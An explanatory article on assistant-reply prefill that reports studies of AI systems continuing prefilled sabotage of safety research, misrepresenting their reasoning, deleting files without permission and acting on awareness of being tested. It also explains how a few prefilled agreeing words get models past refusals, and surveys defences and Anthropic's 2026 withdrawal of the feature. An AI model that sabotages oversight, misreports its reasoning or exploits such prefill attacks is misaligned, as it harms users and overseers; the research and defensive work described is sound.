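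Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's models notice when an answer has been prefilled. In the experiment, which Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude typically said it was an accident.

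Lindsey then changed the model's activations but not the text. Lindsey extracted a vector for the concept of bread from a context in which the model was about to talk about it, and added the vector to the activations on the original sentence, before the prefilled word. In successful trials, Claude Opus 4.1 now said that it had meant to say "bread" and invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

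Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words and measured how often the model called the word an accident. The rate fell significantly when the injection was in a particular range of layers, with the largest effect slightly past the middle of the model. Several controls narrowed down the cause:

- Lindsey also injected the vector for an unrelated word, to check whether any disturbance would do.
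- Injecting the matching vector after the prefill, in the question about the accident, did not have a similar effect.
- Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection had not simply overwritten it.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drop, though many other Claude models showed a smaller one.

These results suggest that Claude's answer depends partly on its internal state before the prefilled word, but they don't show that it looks up a stored intention. As Lindsey notes, the model could draw on any stage of processing between the raw sentence and the finished prediction. The vector might make the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looks like a natural association. The copying test doesn't rule this out, because a model can repeat a sentence correctly and still represent its meaning differently.

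The ability is also unreliable. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4 and 4.1 had to report whether someone had injected a concept and name it, and they succeeded only about 20% of the time under the best settings. But a model's denial is weak evidence that it has detected nothing. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its activations contained clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection works, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

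### Whether models recognise inserted text

Most evaluators cannot change a model's activations, but they can ask it which text it wrote. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well models answer that question. A model might reject a prefill about taking over the world just because of its content, so the researchers used trivial questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings, then wrote text in its name that argued for the other option.

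The inserted text was unfinished reasoning, the first 25 or so words of an answer, or a complete earlier answer. After the model continued, the researchers asked it whether it had written all of its messages itself. They had only eight models to work with, because 23 of the 75 combinations of model and provider reliably continued a half-written sentence, and many of those models had too few stable preferences.

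Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of the inserted texts that opposed its preferences, depending on the type, and never disowned text it had actually written. The study combines these two abilities into one score:

balanced accuracy = (share of inserted texts identified + share of own texts recognised) / 2

For inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored (35.2% + 100%) / 2 = 67.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Four of the eight models almost never identified inserted text. Results depended heavily on how the question was worded, and with the most effective prompting, Opus 4.5 identified 95% of the inserted reasoning.

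Identifying inserted text and resisting it were largely separate. When the researchers prefilled the opening of an answer, Opus 4.5 identified the text but still followed it in 28% of cases. When they inserted a complete earlier answer, it did so in 4% of cases, and in another 28% it returned to its own preference without identifying the text.

The style of the inserted text mainly affected whether Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign, while its content mainly affected whether the model resisted it. When another model reworded the text without changing its argument, the odds of identification were 4.7 times higher, but resistance changed little. When the text argued against Opus 4.5's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance were 32 times higher and the odds of identification only 1.7 times higher.

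Tests on longer, more realistic transcripts are harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues had models continue sessions that already contained seriously misaligned actions, Opus 4.5 afterwards disowned 88% of them. But the researchers had no comparable sessions in which Opus 4.5 had misbehaved on its own, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown misaligned actions it had taken itself.

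Their tests on ordinary coding sessions suggest it might. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a session as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful sessions. Some models also relied on accidental clues. Inspect, the software that ran the tests, had left hidden tags in messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that the text wasn't its own. Removing the tags changed the results substantially.

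Models rarely point out replaced turns unprompted. When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models only to continue conversations containing such turns, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever remarked on the replacement. In one conversation, the inserted assistant turn contained a boast about committing fraud, and Opus 4.5 answered that the earlier responses were "not things I would actually say".

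### Prefilled histories in system cards

AI companies use the same technique before they release a model, and describe the results in system cards, their reports on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model only selected partners could use, covers an audit with about 2,300 sessions per model. Another AI model acts as the investigator and can write assistant turns for the model under test. One measure, "full-turn prefill susceptibility", is how badly the tested model behaves after the investigator inserts harmful assistant turns.

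Anthropic distinguishes this from prefilling an incomplete turn, which it calls more powerful but doesn't generally offer to outside users on its newer models.

Outside testers examined whether Mythos Preview would compromise AI safety research, and it never did so unprompted. They then gave it sessions with prefilled histories, in which the assistant had already begun to undermine the research on a small scale. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When the models did continue, Mythos Preview's output misrepresented its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. The testers would not have seen this difference between the models without the prefilled histories.

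The figures do not say how likely sabotage is in real use, because a model would first have to start it:

P(sabotage) = P(start) × P(continue, given a start)

If a model started sabotage in one session out of 100,000 and continued in 7% of those, it would continue sabotage in about one session out of 1.4 million. Anthropic was disappointed by the result but considers it a fairly narrow weakness. A model's resistance to prefill doesn't necessarily improve with the rest of its behaviour. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but slightly worse on this one.

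For another test in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic took real sessions of its coding agent in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session off just before that action and had both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 generate the next step. Since a model may behave differently after text from another model, Anthropic used sessions from both. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets of sessions, but the difference between the models depended heavily on which one had produced the session. Each model chose a destructive action less than half the time, even though every original session had led to one.

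### When the model can tell

Suppose a model continues prefilled sabotage in only 3% of cases. It may stop in the other 97% because it rejects sabotage, or because it recognises that someone else wrote the text and concludes that it is being tested. If d is the share of cases in which it recognises the text, the observed rate is

c = d × c(recognised) + (1 − d) × c(unrecognised)

Suppose the model recognises that it didn't write the text in 88% of cases, the share of misaligned sessions that Opus 4.5 disowned when asked. If it always stops when it recognises this, the 3% of cases in which it continues the sabotage must all come from the other 12%, where it continues 0.03 / 0.12 = 25% of the time. If recognition makes no difference, it continues 3% of the time in both groups. The test result fits either possibility. In real use, the model would have started the sabotage itself, so its rate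 of continuing when it doesn't recognise the text as someone else's is probably the better guide.

The error could also be in the opposite direction, because a model that interprets the inserted text as fiction or an exercise might continue it more readily than it would in real work.

In the experiments on games and other trivial preferences, models often returned to their own view without identifying the inserted text as foreign, which offers some reassurance. They may do the same with sabotage, but results on trivial preferences don't establish that. What a model says during a test also doesn't settle whether it can tell that it is being tested. In the outside testers' continuation test, Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test only 2.2% of the time. Yet when they asked it to tell real sessions from ones generated in the same way as the test, it was right 74% of the time.

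Anthropic's more recent models appear to act on such suspicions more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of internal activations found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit sessions with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. The 43% figure covers the whole audit, so it doesn't show how much of the awareness comes from prefilled turns.

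Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators report identification and resistance separately and make prefills more realistic. Evaluators can start from the model's own sessions, or at least imitate its style, which made Opus 4.5 less likely to identify inserted text. They should also compare the raw requests to find stray tags and other formatting differences. After the test, they can ask the model which turns it wrote, and ask the same about untouched sessions to measure false alarms. Asking afterwards is better because warning a model about prefills in advance also makes it more likely to disown text it did write.

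## Why prefill weakens refusals and what defences achieve

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. A model that almost always refuses may comply more than half the time if someone else starts its reply with a few words agreeing to help. The model then starts generating after the point where it would have refused.

### Safety training acts on the first few tokens

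Qi and colleagues (ICLR 2025) call this problem "shallow safety alignment". When they gave models 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then prefilled "I apologize, but I cannot" on the base version, which has had no safety training, and its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Even a model that has only learned to predict text usually continues a refusal, because people who begin by declining rarely go on to help.

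Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words. To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers that another model had written and compared the predictions of the trained and base models at every token. Let x be the request and h₁, …, hₙ the tokens of the harmful answer. The difference at position k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

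Dₖ = Σ p_trained(v | x, h₁, …, hₖ₋₁) · ln [p_trained(v | x, h₁, …, hₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, h₁, …, hₖ₋₁)]

The sum runs over all tokens v, and Dₖ is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. Suppose that at the first position, the base model gives 90% to a token that starts to comply and 10% to one that starts to refuse, while the trained model gives them 2% and 98%. D₁ is then about 2.16. If at the twentieth position the base model still gives 90% and 10% but the trained model gives 88% and 12%, D₂₀ is only 0.002. These numbers are invented, but the measured curves for Llama and Gemma models were also high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

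Qi and colleagues attribute this to how companies train models. People who write sample replies for training do not write ones that start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model receives scores for replies it generates itself. Once these replies begin with a refusal, the model hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice in recovering from one.

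The probability of the whole harmful answer is p(h₁ | x) times the probability of the rest given h₁. Suppose training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. After training, the model gives the harmful answer in 9 cases out of 10,000 without a prefill. With h₁ prefilled, it does so in 90% of cases, the same as before training.

### Where a small model loses the refusal

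Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied why prefill weakens refusals in four open-weight models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A linear probe estimated how harmful each request was from the model's activations at the last token of the request. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a short affirmative prefill reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%, but the probe's average harm score for the harmful requests that the model now answered was 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

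The prefill could not have lowered that score, because it comes after the request and activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The measurement does show that the model had clearly detected the harm and complied anyway. With a weaker prefill, the model still refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and the harm score predicted which ones somewhat better than chance. The harm signal therefore still affects the outcome, but a strong prefill outweighs it.

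Kwon then changed the activations of Qwen2.5 1.5B to see what would restore refusals. In one experiment, Kwon added the vector for harm to the activations of the prefill and the 18 tokens after it. Adding it to only the first half of these tokens, which includes the prefill, restored refusals in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it to all of them (41%). Adding it to only the second half restored refusals in 6% of cases, even at double strength.

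In another experiment, Kwon took the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied, and added it to the activations in the early part of replies to new requests. The model refused 74% of these requests. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

The most informative experiment blocked attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. When Kwon stopped the first few generated tokens from attending to the prefill, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt changed almost nothing. Kwon repeated this on the base version of the model, which has no safety training for a prefill to suppress. Harmful content fell there too, from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when the blocked attention was to other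 parts of the prompt.

A prefill therefore seems to work mainly because language models continue text in keeping with how it begins, rather than because it switches off a safety mechanism. Safety training also has an effect, since when Kwon blocked attention to the prefill, the safety-trained model shifted far more probability towards refusal words than the base model did.

Replacing the activations at the start of the reply with ones from harmful requests restored refusals in every case. In the control, activations from harmless requests had the same effect, because the replacement itself disrupted the reply.

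Kwon repeated the main interventions on Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, with similar results, and ran more limited checks on larger models. The prefill reduced refusals from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 100% to 15% on a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. Blocking attention also reduced harmful content on the 7B base model, but it did not reliably restore refusals on the safety-trained version.

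Larger models also predict one token at a time, so they probably continue a prefill for the same basic reason as small ones. Tests on small models can't show how strongly larger models' safety training resists a prefill. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful prefill of 100 tokens. At least one larger model therefore had the same weakness, but the test measured only behaviour and can't confirm that the cause is the same.

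### Training a model to recover

If a model never practises refusing halfway through an answer, the obvious remedy is to let it practise. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request x, the beginning of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r that follows abruptly. To preserve the model's other abilities, they mixed in ordinary requests x′ with the model's original answers y′. Training minimised

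0.2 · average of −ln p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) + 0.8 · average of −ln p(y′ | x′)

In half the cases, k was zero, so the refusal came straight after the request. In the other half, k was a random number from 1 to 100. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B Chat gave a harmful reply.

| Harmful tokens prefilled | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
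| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The defence made Llama's ordinary answers only slightly worse. Their win rate against an older OpenAI model's answers fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Later tests with longer prefills were less encouraging. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) applied this kind of training to Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. Prefilling a short fixed opening then succeeded in only 0.3% of cases, but prefilling 500 tokens of a harmful answer succeeded in 60.1%. The result depends partly on the model, since the success rate in the same 500-token test fell to 6.7% for Qwen3.5 4B. The original training's limit of 100 tokens may also contribute.

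In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) vary the wording of the prefill instead of its length. They mainly aim to protect open-weight models against edits that remove refusals from the weights, but part of the training addresses prefill. At each training step, they follow every harmful request with one of 86 affirmative openings, chosen at random, and train the model to refuse after it. The openings range from formal sentences to headings and lists, and the tests use different openings from those in training.

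A classifier scored the harm in each reply from 0 to 1. Under prefill, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.101 with no defence, 0.062 with INSEP but without its varied openings, and 0.022 with full INSEP. Across eight models, INSEP reduced the average from 0.339 to 0.036. ReFAT, an older defence, had made Qwen2.5 7B much more vulnerable to prefill. Adding the varied openings to ReFAT reduced the model's average from 0.532 to 0.199, which was still about twice that of the undefended model.

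Low harm under prefill is not enough to recommend a defence, because the defended model may also refuse harmless requests or give incoherent replies. INSEP raised refusals of harmless requests from 5.1% to 6.4% on Qwen2.5 7B and left the score on a general knowledge test unchanged, but on Microsoft's Phi-4 the defended model refused 21.7% of harmless requests. When Brugere and colleagues removed the part of the training that rewards answering harmless requests, harm under prefill fell to 0.010, but the model refused 29% of harmless requests and only 59% of its replies were coherent.

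Consistency training aims to make a model behave the same way whether or not someone has tampered with its context. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) give the original model a harmful request without a prefill and record its probabilities for the first token of the reply. They then give the same request, with a prefill, to the model being trained. At every position in the prefill, they push its prediction towards the recorded probabilities, so it learns to begin a refusal at any of these points. A smaller part of the training uses ordinary refusal examples.

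They measure how much a prefill raises compliance:

prefill attack rate = P(comply | request and prefill) − P(comply | request alone)

The rate fell from 52% to 0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36% to 0% on Gemma 3 27B. Llama's score on the general knowledge test fell slightly, from 59.4% to 58.6%. The prefill test had only 50 pairs of requests and prefills, so a small weakness could have gone unnoticed. A model that complied in 3% of such cases would show no failures in about one in five tests of this size.

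Gautam and colleagues also tried to make the model's internal activations consistent, which had worked against other jailbreaks. It failed here for the same reason that Kwon's harm score could not change. These methods compare activations over the request's tokens, which are identical with and without a prefill, so the model has almost nothing to learn from. One version raised the attack rate on Gemma from 36% to 80%.

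The paper reports that training against other problems gives some protection against prefill attacks. For example, training Gemma not to give in to a user's wrong suggestions reduced the prefill attack rate from 52% to 34%. But elsewhere the paper gives Gemma's rate before this training as 36%, and by that figure the training hardly helped.

Other defences against jailbreaks in the prompt also give uneven protection. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method reduced the average success rate of prefills from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, but prefills still succeeded against Llama 3 8B 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly safety training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Presenting the training examples in planned stages raised average suppression between positions 20 and 100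 to 9.0, from 3.3 with a standard method. The paper attributes the model's better resistance to prefill to this deeper suppression.

### Restoring the refusal while the model runs

A safety-trained model has learned to select between refusing and complying in the first tokens of the assistant's turn. Two defences use these tokens without changing the model's weights.

Yang and colleagues tracked two signals in the model's activations: a refusal signal, related to words of refusal, and a harm signal, related to words such as "harmful" and "illegal". They measured both in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. In successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal signal fell from 1.57 at the start of the prefill to 0.72 at its end, while the harm signal fell only from 1.55 to 1.30. The refusal signal then averaged 0.23 in the generated reply, compared with 1.58 in attacks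 that failed.

Their defence, J-Anchor, reads both signals at the word "assistant" in the generation prompt, before the prefill begins. If neither is clearly above normal, it does nothing. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal:

target = ρ · max(refusal signal, harm signal)

The constant ρ is 3 for most models and 2 for Gemma 4, so J-Anchor aims for two or three times the stronger of the two signals rather than just restoring the earlier one. At each token of the prefill, the software adds enough of the refusal vectors to make up any shortfall from this target. During the reply, it intervenes again whenever the signal drops below its original level.

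This table gives the share of successful attacks on StrongREJECT, without and with J-Anchor. The last column gives refusals without prefill on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Short fixed prefill | 500-token prefill | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 7.6% → 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% | 12.0% → 16.0% |
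| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% | 6.0% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.7% → 3.8% | 90.7% → 11.5% | 4.0% → 5.6% |

Accuracy on two sets of 100 maths problems stayed within a few points of the original models' accuracy, as long as the correction was not applied to harmless requests. When Yang and colleagues applied it to every request, Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy on the harder set fell from 87% to 43%.

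They also replaced the refusal vectors with random ones. The short prefill still succeeded in 49.5% of cases on Llama, so the choice of vector clearly mattered there. But random vectors reduced success on Gemma to 0.3%. As in Kwon's discarded experiment, any large enough disturbance seems to have stopped Gemma from continuing the prefill.

J-Anchor can also miss a harmful request that doesn't look harmful. In one test, an attacker approached the subject gradually over several turns and then added a 500-token prefill. The defence did not switch on in 16 of 100 conversations, and 13 of those 16 ended in a harmful reply, compared with one of the other 84.

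In Zhang and colleagues' defence, the software copies the conversation about every 100 tokens during a reply, adds the tokens that open a new assistant turn, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after a harmful prefill of 500 tokens. A faster version uses a linear probe to read the activations at the inserted tokens instead of generating a trial reply, but it requires access to the model's internals.

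The increase in refusals of harmless requests is harder to establish. When Yang and colleagues tested the version with trial replies on Llama 3.1 8B, refusals on XSTest rose from 7.6% to 40.8% according to one automatic judge and from 6.8% to 11.6% according to another.

### Classifiers outside the model

A separate classifier can read the conversation and block harmful text even if the main model does not refuse. Zhang and colleagues tested two classifiers on harmful prefills of 500 tokens. On its own, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time. Meta's Llama Guard 4 blocked 91.0% to 94.9% of cases, depending on the set of requests, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 blocked 95.6% to 99.6%. This was an easy test because the prefills were long and plainly harmful. With a prefill of a few agreeable words, a classifier would have no harmful output to detect until the model wrote some.

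Llama Guard also flagged 13.2% of questions in the general knowledge test and 6.7% of programming tasks, but only 1.3% of the harmless questions in XSTest. That many false alarms on knowledge questions and programming tasks could be unacceptable in an application for students or programmers.

Zhang and colleagues also object that such classifiers usually check a reply after the model has finished it. If the application displays the text as it arrives, the user has already read it by then. A host can hold the reply back until the check is done, which delays the answer, or check it in pieces, which requires more computation.

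A classifier can instead read the request before generation starts, so a prefill cannot affect its judgement. Kwon's harm probe did this on Qwen2.5 1.5B and separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions without error. But it was much worse at recognising harmful requests from a source with different phrasing, and it flagged 12% of the harmless questions in XSTest. A host that allows prefill should also check the prefill, because the developer can write anything there.

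### Effects on legitimate prefill

A defence could break legitimate uses of prefill, such as an opening brace for JSON or an unfinished story, even if it leaves ordinary answers intact. There is little evidence on this. Yang and colleagues measured needless refusals only on requests without a prefill, and Gautam and colleagues did not test harmless prefills. The defences differ enough in design to suggest where problems are likely.

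J-Anchor activates, if at all, before the model reads the prefill, so adding a prefill can't trigger it. If a request for product details in JSON doesn't trigger the defence, the model continues from a prefilled opening brace as usual. If a harmless request triggers it by mistake, the defence pushes the model away from the developer's prefill at every token. A question about household chemicals might then produce a brace followed by an apology, which isn't valid JSON.

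Zhang and colleagues' check generates its trial reply on a copy, so it affects a legitimate prefill only if it raises a false alarm. External classifiers also affect legitimate prefills only when they raise false alarms.

Consistency training carries a different risk because it teaches the model to predict the beginning of a reply at positions where the reply is already under way. The training uses harmful requests, so the model may learn to do this only for them. If it learned to do this more generally, it would respond to a legitimate prefill by starting over, perhaps with an introductory sentence after the brace. Training on varied openings could have a similar effect, though INSEP's training on ordinary answers to harmless requests should limit it. Adding harmless prefills with correct continuations to the training data would address the problem directly.

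Developers who host a defended model can send their usual prefilled requests to both it and the original model, then compare how often each continues the prefill correctly. It helps to include harmless requests on sensitive subjects, where false alarms are most likely.

### Hosted APIs and open weights

Rejecting prefill, as Anthropic now does on its newest models, stops the attack completely on a hosted API but also prevents legitimate uses. A company that keeps prefill can combine training with the other defences, since customers can't switch off a classifier or change activations on its servers. It can also monitor for abuse and close accounts.

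These defences don't constrain someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because they can leave out J-Anchor or a classifier. Only safety training is built into the weights. Gautam and colleagues cite research that found all the major open-weight models of the time vulnerable to prefill attacks.

Training a model to recover can stop people who only write a prefill, but it offers little protection against those who train the model further. After Brugere and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3.2 1B on harmful examples, its harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. None of the six other defences they tested did much better. Qi and colleagues' recovery training also left Llama 2 vulnerable to such retraining.

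Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company and control neither the weights nor the server. The host can disable prefill, run J-Anchor or put a classifier in front of the model, just as the developer of a closed model can. If it offers prefill without J-Anchor or a classifier, its customers can exploit the weakness without downloading the model.

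## Anthropic's withdrawal of prefill in 2026

Anthropic stopped accepting prefill with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and has rejected it on every model released since. The change blocks the attack described in the previous section, but Anthropic's only published explanation is that newer models follow instructions well enough for most developers to manage without prefill.

### From extension to removal

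A year earlier, Anthropic was still extending the feature. Anthropic's release notes give these dates for its own API:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Developers can prefill replies in requests that use tools |
| 14 November 2025 | Structured outputs enter beta on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 |
| 29 January 2026 | Structured outputs leave beta on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 launches without prefill |
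| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 launches without prefill |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launch without prefill |
| 7 October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 launches without prefill |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic retires Sonnet 4.5, which accepted prefill |

Structured outputs, the main substitute, left beta only a week before Anthropic released the first model without prefill. They were still in beta on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry at the end of January. Anthropic announced the loss of prefill in its release note for Opus 4.6 but didn't mention it in the one for Sonnet 4.6.

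Older models still accepted prefills, so an application broke only when someone switched it to a newer model. As of December 2026, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, are the two models on Anthropic's own API that still accept a prefill, as long as reasoning is off. Opus 4.5 retires on 22 January 2027, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic has not announced a retirement date for Haiku 4.5 and gives at least 60 days' notice, so it should remain available until at least February 2027.

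Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so Sonnet 4.5 may remain available there for longer. Researchers can also apply to Anthropic for continued access to some retired models, including Opus 4.1.

### Errors in software that never used prefill

If the last message comes from the assistant, the newer models return an error that begins "This model does not support assistant message prefill". Some people got this error without trying to prefill anything, because their software called the model when the history happened to end with an assistant message.

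jcbjoe, in *Tool calls fail on Claude 4.6 models*, reported that tool calls in Pipecat, a framework for voice agents, failed with this error on Sonnet 4.6. In *Discourse AI*, the user of a forum bot described the same error after moving from Claude 4.5, which had worked well, to 4.6.

Users of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, had similar trouble. One wrote in *HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model* that ordinary chat worked but creating a file failed, although it worked with Gemini. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, another user posted an error from 20 June 2026, more than four months after the model's release, and estimated that over 70% of requests failed.

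On earlier models, the API treated the last message in such a request as a prefill, and Claude tried to extend it. Claude might add a sentence to a finished answer or write almost nothing. Some of this software was probably already slightly faulty, and it failed completely on the new models.

### Adding a message that says "continue"

The quickest fix is to add a user message at the end. The developers of LiveKit, another framework for voice agents, chose a blank one, according to jcbjoe. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) announced an automatic version of this fix on 2 April, eight weeks after Opus 4.6 came out. Before this change, Agno's users could get silent failures or malformed requests. Agno now checks the model's version and adds the message only where prefill is unavailable, whichever company hosts the model. Developers can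 replace the default text, "continue", with their own.

These repairs stop the error but don't restore prefill. Suppose the developer of the zoology tutor still ends the ant question with "The answer is (":

| Method | What follows the question in the model's input | Likely start of the new text |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | An open assistant turn containing "The answer is (" | "C" |
| Added "continue" | A closed assistant turn containing "The answer is (", a user turn containing "continue", and a new assistant turn | "C", "The answer is (C)" or a remark about the unfinished sentence |
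| Added blank message | The same, but with a blank user turn | The same, or a question about what the user wants |
| Instruction in the system message to begin with "The answer is (" | A new assistant turn | Usually "The answer is (", without a guarantee |

The added message also has the user's authority, although the user never wrote it. Suppose an agent ends its message with "Should I delete the old backups?" and the framework adds "continue" because the history ends with an assistant message. Claude could reasonably take this as permission. It would be safer to add a message explaining that it comes from the software and that the user has not replied. The framework can't put this notice in a system message, because Anthropic doesn't allow one directly after an ordinary assistant message.

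The software must also keep the added message in the history, because leaving it out of the next request would count as an edit, with the cache costs and errors described earlier. Often it is better to find out why the software called the model. If the assistant has finished its answer and requested no tool, the software should wait for the user.

### Anthropic's replacements for each use

In its migration advice, Anthropic goes through the common uses of prefill and suggests a replacement for each.

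For JSON, Anthropic recommends structured outputs, or asking for the format and retrying if the reply doesn't fit. A schema controls the whole reply, so most developers who prefilled an opening brace gain from the change. Anthropic also mentions YAML, but structured outputs produce JSON, so a developer who needs YAML has to convert the result or rely on an instruction in the prompt.

For classification, Anthropic suggests structured outputs or a tool whose input field accepts only the valid labels. The tool is now the weaker choice on some models. Opus 5.5 rejects forced tool calls, so it might answer in plain text instead. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends explaining in the prompt when to use the tool. Haiku 5.5 still accepts a forced call but then skips its reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*.

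With a prefill, the ant question needed only one token of output. Haiku 5.5 reasons by default, and its reasoning counts towards the token limit, so the old limit of one token could leave no room for an answer. The new format also costs more. At Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, a million one-token labels would cost $20, while a million ten-token JSON objects would cost $200, plus any reasoning. The total bill would rise by a smaller proportion, because the input, at 200 tokens per question, would cost $800 either way.

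To keep Claude from writing an introduction before its answer, Anthropic suggests the instruction "Respond directly without preamble", together with examples of openings to avoid. The developer can also ask Claude to put its answer between two tags, then discard everything outside them. This gives nearly all the benefit of a prefill. If Claude still writes an introduction, code can remove it. This is easy when the introduction is on a separate line, such as "Here is the summary:", but harder when it shares a sentence with the answer.

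**Unnecessary refusals.** Anthropic acknowledges that developers used prefill to get past refusals. It says that Claude is now much better at judging when to refuse, and that a clear user message should be enough. Its audit partly supports this, since Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of needless refusals among the Claude models compared. But developers whose legitimate requests Claude still refuses can no longer use prefill to get around the refusal. Anthropic probably could not have kept that option for legitimate requests alone, because prefilling the same few words of agreement also works for harmful ones.

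For ordinary developers, the largest loss is the ability to continue an interrupted reply exactly where it stopped. Anthropic suggests that they instead tell Claude in a user message that its previous reply was interrupted, quote the end of that reply and ask Claude to continue. In the notation of the first section, this moves the unfinished text from y to x, so it no longer determines where the new reply begins.

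Suppose a product description in JSON breaks off after `"price": "49.` and the full price is 49.99. With a prefill, Claude would continue with `99"`. Asked to continue in a new message, it might repeat the whole field, start the object again, or first confirm that it is continuing. The application could remove duplicated text by finding the longest ending of the old text that also begins the new text. This fails if Claude rewords the passage, and it can remove too much from repetitive text such as a row of zeros.

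Anthropic also suggests retrying the whole request if the delay doesn't matter. For JSON and code, this is usually safer than joining two pieces, although the developer pays for the output twice. For a story or an essay, a slightly uneven join may be acceptable. Current models can write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply, so developers should need to retry or join replies less often. A lost connection or a user who presses "stop" still leaves a fragment.

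Some developers prefilled reminders to keep Claude on track in long conversations. Anthropic tells them to put these reminders in the user's turn or supply them through tools. Developers can also use mid-conversation system messages on models that support them. These methods can remind Claude that it is playing a character such as Sherlock Holmes, but they can't guarantee that its reply opens in character, as a prefilled `[Sherlock Holmes]` did.

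### What outside researchers lost

Anthropic's migration advice is for application developers and offers researchers no other way to choose how a reply begins. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, includes a setup in which an AI auditor can force a reply to begin with any text. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot give an auditor this tool for Claude's newest models through the public API.

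Some researchers have already had to cut tests that depend on prefill. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used a set of test scenarios, 23 of which mentioned prefill. The researchers judged that eight of these couldn't work without it and removed them for every model that didn't support it, leaving 149 scenarios for those models. Haiku 4.5 was the only model they tested that supported prefill.

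In one of the eight scenarios, the auditor had to start Claude's reasoning with the words "To achieve my long-term goals most effectively, I" and see whether the rest showed signs of power-seeking. The auditor could instead ask Claude about its goals, but Claude would then choose how to begin. The researchers lost only a small share of their scenarios, but the lost ones covered behaviour that a direct question may not reveal.

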